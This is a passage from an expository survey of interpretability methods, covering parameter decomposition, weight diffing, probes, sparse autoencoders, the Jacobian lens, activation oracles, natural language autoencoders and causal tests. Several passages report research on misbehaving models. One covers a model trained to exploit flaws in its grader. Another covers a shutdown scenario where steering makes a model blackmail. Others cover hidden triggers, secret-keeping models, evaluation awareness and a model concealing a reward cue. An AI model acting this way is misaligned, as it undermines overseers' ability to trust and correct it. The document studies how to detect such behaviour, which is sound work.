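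SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model its inventors tried from the APD work, and in two harder ones. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, but used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the ones in the first MLP step that were specific to an athlete's name made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other sentence. The edit worked in only one direction, since the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. With so little data, most subcomponents were unused, and training could have used them to build a new computation instead of describing the model's own. Christensen and Smith added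 another penalty to discourage this.

### Decomposing every layer of a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's random removals but adds a search for the most damaging ones. Its objective has five terms:

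L = β₁·A + β₂·R + β₃·G + β₄·F + β₅·D

A is the largest change in the model's output that an optimiser can find by varying the amounts of unneeded subcomponents, and R is the change when those amounts are random. G is the sum of the importances, so it favours using few subcomponents. F is an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs. D measures how much of the original weights the subcomponents don't account for. The β values set the balance between these terms.

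The model was small, with four layers and 67 million weights. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever noticeably important, and an average token needed 205 of them. VPD did not split the embedding and unembedding matrices, which hold more than half of the model's weights.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
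|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, the subcomponents reproduce the model almost perfectly. Keeping only the important ones raises the loss by 0.23, so the model's probability for the correct next token falls by about a fifth on average (geometric mean). This drop is real but modest, given that about 98% of the active subcomponents are discarded at each token.

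The worst-case results are less reassuring. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents, the change in output (measured as KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, and the predictions no longer resembled the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every possible attack, because an attacker can add up tiny amounts of noise from thousands of inactive parts. But they say they don't know how much robustness is enough, so for now a subcomponent can be called unneeded only under the removals that researchers have tried.

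VPD seems to find a definite number of parts. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, it still used 6,500 to 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate MLP layers using sparsely active units, used more units whenever they had more available.

Like many models, this one had a head that mostly attended to the previous token. The decomposition showed that the computation behind it came from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that both extended across several heads, which a head-by-head reading would have missed. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

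As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues manually edited one subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output vector u to write the direction for "o", which turned the model's emoticons into surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. The researchers chose emoticons because a few of the model's subcomponents handled them and little else, so other edits may well be harder.

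Larger models have proved difficult. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compared VPD with the paper's own method, ASPD, on a single matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. The test gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It chose correctly 20% of the time for VPD's components, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time for ASPD's. ASPD ties each component to a feature in the model's activations and checks its output at the matrix itself, rather than by its effect on the final prediction. The paper also applied ASPD to a matrix in Qwen3-8B. However, decomposing one matrix is much less than decomposing a whole model, and ASPD gets its advantage by relying more on activations.

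Researchers may not need to search for new parts in the MLP layers at all. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each run raised the loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had one main function. If this holds generally, the obvious split of the two-unit network into its units is a reasonable start for real models too. Attention would still need explaining, because it has no neurons and its computations can extend across heads.

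### Comparing weights before and after further training

When two versions of a model are available, an inspector can subtract one from the other:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

In the first section, changing one outgoing weight of the two-unit network from 1 to 0 did not affect the output for the input (1, 4). Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows the change regardless of the input. Comparing weights is therefore an appealing way to study how a stage of training, such as safety training, changed a model.

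The two versions need a common starting point. Swapping the two hidden units would leave the network's function unchanged, but subtracting the weights would give (−2, 2, 2, −2, 0, 0). Networks trained separately from random weights can differ in this way throughout, so a large difference between their weights may not reflect any difference in what they compute. Further training usually moves the weights in small steps, which keeps the units in place.

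In a large model, further training may change billions of weights slightly, and a list of the differences would be useless. Researchers often summarise each ΔW by its singular value decomposition (SVD):

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,  with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The first term is the largest change. It makes inputs along v₁ produce an extra output along u₁. If a few terms account for most of ΔW, training changed that matrix mainly along a few directions. However, *SVD and VPD*, a blog post on the two methods, points out that the largest direction of change may not matter to what the model computes.

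A two-by-two example shows why. Suppose training adds 3 to the weight from the first input to the first output, and 0.5 to the weight from the second input to the second output. The first change accounts for 97% of ΔW, measured by squared size. But if the first input is always zero in practice, the first change has no effect, and the second causes every difference users notice.

A better comparison would identify which mechanisms changed, not just which numbers. Cao and colleagues suggest "parameter diffing", which would combine decomposition with methods that compare activations, but they leave this for future work.

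### What only data can settle

The weights determine what a model would do with any input, but not which inputs it will get. Even from the complete formula |x₁ − x₂|, we can't tell whether x₁ will ever be larger than x₂ in use. If it never is, the first unit has no effect and a fault in it would do no harm.

Attention shows why it also matters which parts are active together. In VPD, the contribution of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent to an attention score, leaving out the rotation for position, is

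(v_q · xᵢ) × (u_q · u_k) × (v_k · xⱼ)

The middle factor comes from the weights alone and measures how strongly the two would interact. The outer factors depend on the text, and if either is zero, so is the contribution. For example, one query subcomponent in the 67-million-weight model responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. It usually makes no difference to the output after "he" or "she", but tends to matter after "it" or "there", when a matching key subcomponent is also active. The weights alone don't determine whether a pair normally raises or lowers attention, because that depends on the signs of the outer factors, so Bushnaq and colleagues had to take the typical signs from data.

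The decomposition methods study weights, but none uses weights alone, because they all learn which parts matter by running the model on a sample of text. Suppose a model has a mechanism that is triggered only by a secret phrase that is not in the sample. The mechanism is still in the weights, and the subcomponents together may still reproduce it. But its importance would be zero on every text in the sample, and VPD's objective would not reward separating it from the thousands of other parts that seem to do nothing.

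## What can be read from activations while a model runs?

When a secret phrase triggers a hidden mechanism in a model, the mechanism can affect the output only by changing activations, so a recording of the activations contains evidence of it. That evidence is hard to interpret because it consists of a vector of thousands of unlabelled numbers for each token and layer.

Researchers can make these vectors readable in several ways. A probe gives a yes-or-no answer to one question, a sparse autoencoder gives a list of learned features, the Jacobian lens gives a list of words, and the newest methods give whole sentences. Sentences are the easiest of these to read, but they are also the hardest to trust because they can include claims that the vectors don't support.

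### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from an activation. Most probes are linear:

p = σ(w · x + b),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the residual stream at some layer and position, w is a learned direction, b is a learned number, and σ turns any score into a probability p. To build a probe for "this text is in Spanish", a researcher runs the model on passages in known languages and saves the activations. Gradient steps then adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for the Spanish passages and close to 0 for the rest. The model's weights don't change. A probe for Qwen3-8B has 4,097 numbers and needs one dot product per token, which is little enough compute for a deployed product.

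A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. Suppose a model has a stream of three entries, and a probe has w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. For the activation (2, 1, 5), the score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so p is 0.88. Suppose also that the later layers read only the third entry. Changing the first entry from 2 to 0 then lowers p to 0.12 but doesn't change the model's output.

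Real models carry plenty of information they may never use. Neel Nanda describes a case in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited to its work on the Jacobian lens. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves facts about Jordan at the word "Jordan", before it reaches the words that determine which fact is relevant. The residual stream at that position encodes "Chicago" as well as "basketball". A probe for Chicago could work perfectly there, although Chicago has nothing to do with the answer.

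The choice of examples can also mislead researchers. If the Spanish passages are mostly recipes and the others mostly news, the probe may learn to detect food instead of Spanish. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without anyone naming them first. It is a second network that copies activations through a hidden layer, usually one much wider than the stream, since models seem to store more features than the stream has entries:

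f = ReLU(A x + a),  x′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

Each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, fᵢ is the strength of that feature in this activation, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training also sets A, a and c. The classic version minimises

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much this matters.

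Suppose x is (3, 4), c is zero and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild x as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total strength of 7, or as 5 times the third alone. Both are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours one active feature over two. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly inexact. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error.

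After training, each feature is identified only by an index number. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do this.

In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. By May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, had applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. They also found features for deception, flattery and bugs in code.

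The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks unlike those in the training examples. A classifier that used a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

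A likely reason is that a classifier built on SAE features lacks any information the SAE failed to reconstruct, whereas a probe uses the whole activation. Researchers who already know what to look for and have labelled examples can train a probe directly, without an SAE.

SAEs remain useful when researchers don't know what to look for, and they are also useful as building blocks for tracing a computation. In one test described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to answer an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect an output, showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. These features outweighed a feature for "ends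 in 92" that appeared at the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer before calling the tool.

An SAE's dictionary can only contain features that its training data activated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents an SAE to help investigate a model organism that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The SAE did not reliably improve the agents' success in any configuration. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work on the same model, an SAE had helped only when its training text included the documents that researchers had used to teach the model this behavior.

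### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The model already has a way to turn a vector into words: the unembedding matrix U, which it applies after the last layer. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying it early. This is the logit lens:

logit lens(xₗ) = softmax(U norm(xₗ))

xₗ is the stream after layer l, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training and works well near the end of the network. In earlier layers it often gives gibberish, because the model does not yet encode information in the form U reads.

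In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the stream at layer l and position t. The later layers turn this into a change in the final stream at position t and at each later position t′:

change in x_final,t′ ≈ (∂x_final,t′ / ∂xₗ,t) δ

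The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a square matrix in which each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final stream changes as one number at layer l changes. Multiplying the result by U converts it into changes in the token scores, apart from the final rescaling.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to mention a concept with whatever the model happens to be doing in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens:

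Jₗ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂xₗ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

J-lens(xₗ) = softmax(U norm(Jₗ xₗ))

Sorting the scores gives a list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves every vector unchanged.

For example, suppose a stream has two entries, U maps the first to "the" and the second to "spider", and the later layers swap the two entries. For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens ranks "the" first. The J-lens multiplies the activation by the average Jacobian, which gives (0, 1), so it ranks "spider" first, the word this activation will later promote.

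*J-Space* (2026), an article that explains the method, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give tentative next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top.

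In their introductory example, Gurnee and colleagues ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model's reply just counts to five, but the J-lens lists contain words that track the task, including "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. The words "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also appear near the top. In the last few layers, the token the model is about to write replaces these words.

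To compare the methods more systematically, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, though only modestly higher on two. The tuned lens, an older alternative, did worst. It trains a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer early instead of the intermediate concept. On a question where the intermediate concept is "Mars" and the answer is "red", it gives "red" from about 40% of the way through the network. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they wanted to see the steps before the answer.

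### Is the model using the words on the list?

The J-lens is based on how activations affect outputs, so there is more reason to think its readings are causally relevant than a probe's. But it averages those effects, so a word on its list may still play no part in a particular case. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one word's direction in the activation with another's and left the rest unchanged. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

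Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, gives an example of a word that is present but sometimes unused. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The word "Spanish" was about equally common in the lists for both tasks, so nobody could have told from the lists alone that it mattered in only one.

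The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using but doesn't have to report. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, so it was using line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lists at twenty positions in the prompt.

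Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens captures. A model has many more J-lens directions than its stream has entries, so almost any vector could be a mixture of them. The definition therefore limits the mixture: an activation lies in the J-space if it is a sum of at most about 25 J-lens directions, none with a negative coefficient. By this measure, the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has much more influence than that share suggests.

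The researchers showed this with directions they had found without the lens. For each hidden intermediate concept, such as "China", they averaged the activations on prompts that implied it and subtracted the average across all concepts. They then split this probe direction into a J-space part, which held about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, and tried swapping each part on 90 questions.

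| What the researchers swapped | Questions where the answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe direction | 61% |
| The rest of the probe direction | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

Most of what this kind of probe detects, then, had little direct effect on the answer, so the probe's direction mostly reflects something other than the model's reasoning.

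### What the J-lens misses

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts whose name is a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". The lists also have no grammar, so one may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate.

In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model has not yet formed concepts it could put into words, or has formed them in a way that the averaged Jacobian doesn't capture. Even in the middle layers, they can't make sense of some lists.

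The line-length example implies a more serious limit for safety. If training has made a harmful habit automatic, the model might carry it out without any revealing word appearing in the J-space. The researchers therefore don't claim that watching the J-space would catch every harmful plan.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the average. The basic pattern held, and the tests on multilingual text and spelling mistakes worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda attributes to either experimental error or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so that test gave little support for hidden reasoning. The questions may have been too easy, because they involved pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are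 closely related.

They also found that Qwen's single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean", appeared where the model was processing ambiguous sentences, including puns and unexpected line breaks in verse. Steering the model against these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun. Nanda calls this preliminary and suspects that English-centred models have similar concepts that the lens can't identify.

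Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and sees it as a source of hypotheses, about as useful as SAEs but easier to make. Computing the J-lens from four prompts took about an hour on eight GPUs for a model with 397 billion weights.

The paper's title refers to the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, think the parallel is close but point out differences, such as the model's lack of the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. Other commentators doubt that a language model has separate specialised systems to broadcast to. Anthropic says the results don't show whether Claude feels anything, and the answer doesn't affect how well the lens works as a tool.

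### Activation oracles

A list of words leaves a person to guess how they fit together. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. A question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the program adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own stream h in an early layer:

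h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle then answers questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" in words.

Training requires activations paired with questions whose answers are known. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The last kind needs no human labels, so any text can supply more examples. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one GPU.

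The oracles were tested on models trained to keep secrets. In one game, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On a second task, involving hidden instructions in coded text, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

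An oracle might answer correctly without extracting any information about the model's processing. An activation holds a lot of information about the text that produced it, so the oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), this makes oracles hard to evaluate.

To test whether oracles can read information that isn't in the text, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then recorded activations for a prompt that contained only a name. The oracle was asked questions such as what that person's favourite food was. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with the full training. This suggests that oracles can read some information that comes from the weights, but not much, since the models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.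 Accuracy reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference for that model.

Oracles also often guess confidently when they have little evidence, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that simple wording changes shifted scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

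*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes using better training conversations, activations from several layers at once, and a stronger injected signal. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better version of the task that needs no labels.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder (NLA), from May 2026, doesn't need questions or known answers. Its verbalizer, one copy of the model, turns an activation x into a description z, and its reconstructor R, another copy, turns z back into an activation. Training reduces the average error:

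L = average of ‖x − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient steps. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers report success as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect.

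When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

NLAs helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. An oracle would probably not have helped, because the researchers were unlikely to ask it the right question.

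The loss requires a description to be useful to the reconstructor, but not to be true. The two copies could, for instance, have developed a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

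Interventions give stronger evidence. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers edited these descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit changed only the part about the reward, the effect is hard to explain as a push towards particular output words. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

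They also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model didn't put into words. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test, and less often when they steered it away. Making test prompts more realistic never increased the mentions. But in a test designed to tempt the model into blackmail, evaluation awareness showed up in fewer transcripts through the NLA than through the model's written reasoning, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The measure can show that one set of prompts arouses more suspicion than another, but a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it's being tested.

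Individual statements are much less reliable. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description got the subject right but included a false claim that the text mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such false claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

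These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. A claim about what the model was planning can't be checked this way, and the verbalizer could have inferred a plausible plan that the activation doesn't contain. When the stakes justify it, researchers can look for support from a different method. In the rigged-tool case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the graph of SAE features supported this.

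NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing only some tokens could easily miss a trigger phrase. Even a description of the right token might omit the trigger, because a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe it. Simpler methods can still detect it in the activations.

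## How do researchers test an explanation of a model's internals?

A label for an activation is a hypothesis about what the model does with it, even when the label seems to fit well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered the question "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to text about green, mostly in computer code, and both favoured words for green as output. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second feature mainly fed later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. Suppressing it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

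In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) distinguish methods that only observe a network from interventions, which change something in it and record the effect. Reading the texts that activate a feature is observation, and it could not show which of the two features mattered for the question about grass. The main interventions are ablation, activation patching and steering.

### Ablation

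Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component. The researcher runs the model on an input and records some measure of the behaviour, such as the score of the correct answer. They then rerun the same input, but overwrite the component's activation with a reference value and let the later layers compute as usual. If the measure falls, the component mattered on that input.

Setting h₁ to zero in the two-unit network was an ablation. Zero was a sensible reference value there because h₁ is often zero, but in a large model zero may be a poor choice. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, and later layers subtract 10 from it. Setting the activation to zero gives those layers −10 instead of a value between −1 and 1, and the model's output may get much worse even though the neuron carries hardly any information. Researchers therefore often substitute the neuron's average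 activation, or its activation on a different input.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define two scores for a component or circuit:

necessity = 1 − M(component removed) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything else removed) / M(intact model)

For the input (3, 1), the two-unit network outputs 2. Removing the first unit reduces the output to 0, so that unit's necessity is 1. Removing the second unit leaves the output at 2, so the first unit's sufficiency is also 1. On (1, 4), removing the first unit changes nothing, so it affects the output only when x₁ is larger.

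According to Barez and colleagues, circuits in language models typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and few are small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They also recommend repeating each ablation on random sets of components of the same size. If removing ten random attention heads does about as much damage as removing the ten in the proposed circuit, those ten have no special role.

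### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In this example, the original prompt is "Dallas is in the state of" and the altered prompt is "Oakland is in the state of". The measure is the score for "Texas" minus the score for "California". The numbers in the example are made up.

1. On the original prompt, the difference is 3, which makes "Texas" about 20 times as likely as "California".
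2. On the altered prompt, it is −1, which makes "California" 2.7 times as likely as "Texas".
3. The researcher runs the altered prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with its output from the original run. The difference rises to 2, so "Texas" is now 7.4 times as likely.

The share of the effect restored is

(patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 75%

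The researcher changed only that activation, so the change must have caused the shift. For this pair of prompts, the head's output carries enough information to move the answer most of the way from California to Texas.

The result doesn't show what that information is. The head might be passing on "Texas", or only "Dallas", which later layers then convert into a state. The result also doesn't show that the head contributes 75% of the effect. A later component that relays the head's output might also restore 75%, so the shares for different components can add up to far more than 100%. The model might also be able to answer "Texas" without the head. To test that, the researcher would copy the Oakland activation into the Dallas run and see whether "Texas" loses its lead.

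Even a result of 100% can be trivial. Copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives 100%, because the model computes its next-token scores from that vector alone. The ratio can also fall outside 0 to 100%. A patched difference of 4 would give 125%, and one of −2 would give −25%. If the two prompts have nearly equal scores before patching, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage means little.

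Researchers can test a claim about what an activation represents by choosing which prompt to patch from. If the head's output represents the state, copying it from "Houston is in the state of" should work as well as copying it from the Dallas prompt. Causal scrubbing extends this check to a whole hypothesis by replacing activations with ones from inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right, then checking whether the model still behaves the same way. In an interchange intervention, researchers use inputs that should differ in one respect and see whether the output changes in that respect.

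Patching a single direction, rather than a whole activation, can make it look as if the model uses that direction when it doesn't. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for cities in Texas and −1 for cities in California, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but a positive value would make later layers favour "Texas". The activation is therefore (1, 0) for Dallas and (−1, 0) for Oakland. If a researcher patches the Dallas value into the Oakland activation along only the diagonal direction (1, 1), the result is (0, 1) and the model answers "Texas". The diagonal then appears to be the model's representation of the state, but the patch has switched on a dormant pathway that the model doesn't use for this question. Copying the whole Dallas activation would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, which would reveal the mistake.

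Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. Wu and colleagues replied that their own method, which searches for such directions, still produces explanations that help people predict and control a model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) think the two sides wanted different things from an explanation. The difference matters for a safety claim because a researcher can control an answer through a dormant pathway without learning how the model normally reaches it.

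### Steering

To test a label by steering, researchers shift the residual stream along the labelled direction at several strengths and observe how the output changes. If the label is right, the change should match it and grow with the strength of the shift, while output on unrelated tasks stays normal. Random directions of the same length are a useful control, because a large enough shift in any direction disrupts a model.

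Anthropic steered Claude Haiku 4.5 towards several features related to desperation, using a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Without steering, the model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Steering towards one of the features led it to blackmail, while steering towards the others, which had similar labels, did not. This is a good reason to monitor that feature, but it doesn't show that the feature would ever become so active without steering.

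### Attribution graphs

Ablation, patching and steering can only test a component that researchers already suspect is involved. An attribution graph helps them find candidates by tracing one output back through the features that contributed to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these graphs.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP steps. Each of its features reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers then substitute these features for the MLPs to build a replacement model. For each prompt, they add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they fix the attention shares at their values from the original run. The activations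 and output then match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

For example, if a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge between them would be 2. A feature's total input is the sum of all the edges into it. A full graph can have millions of edges, so a program removes the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then group features with similar roles.

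*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. On the first, which identifies the state and then retrieves its capital, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features for naming a capital. Both groups then promoted "Austin". On the second, edges ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", as would be expected if the model had memorised a link between them.

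The researchers settled their labels and groups before testing them on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They then found "California" features by asking the same question about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step route was therefore at least part of how the model answered, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that result.

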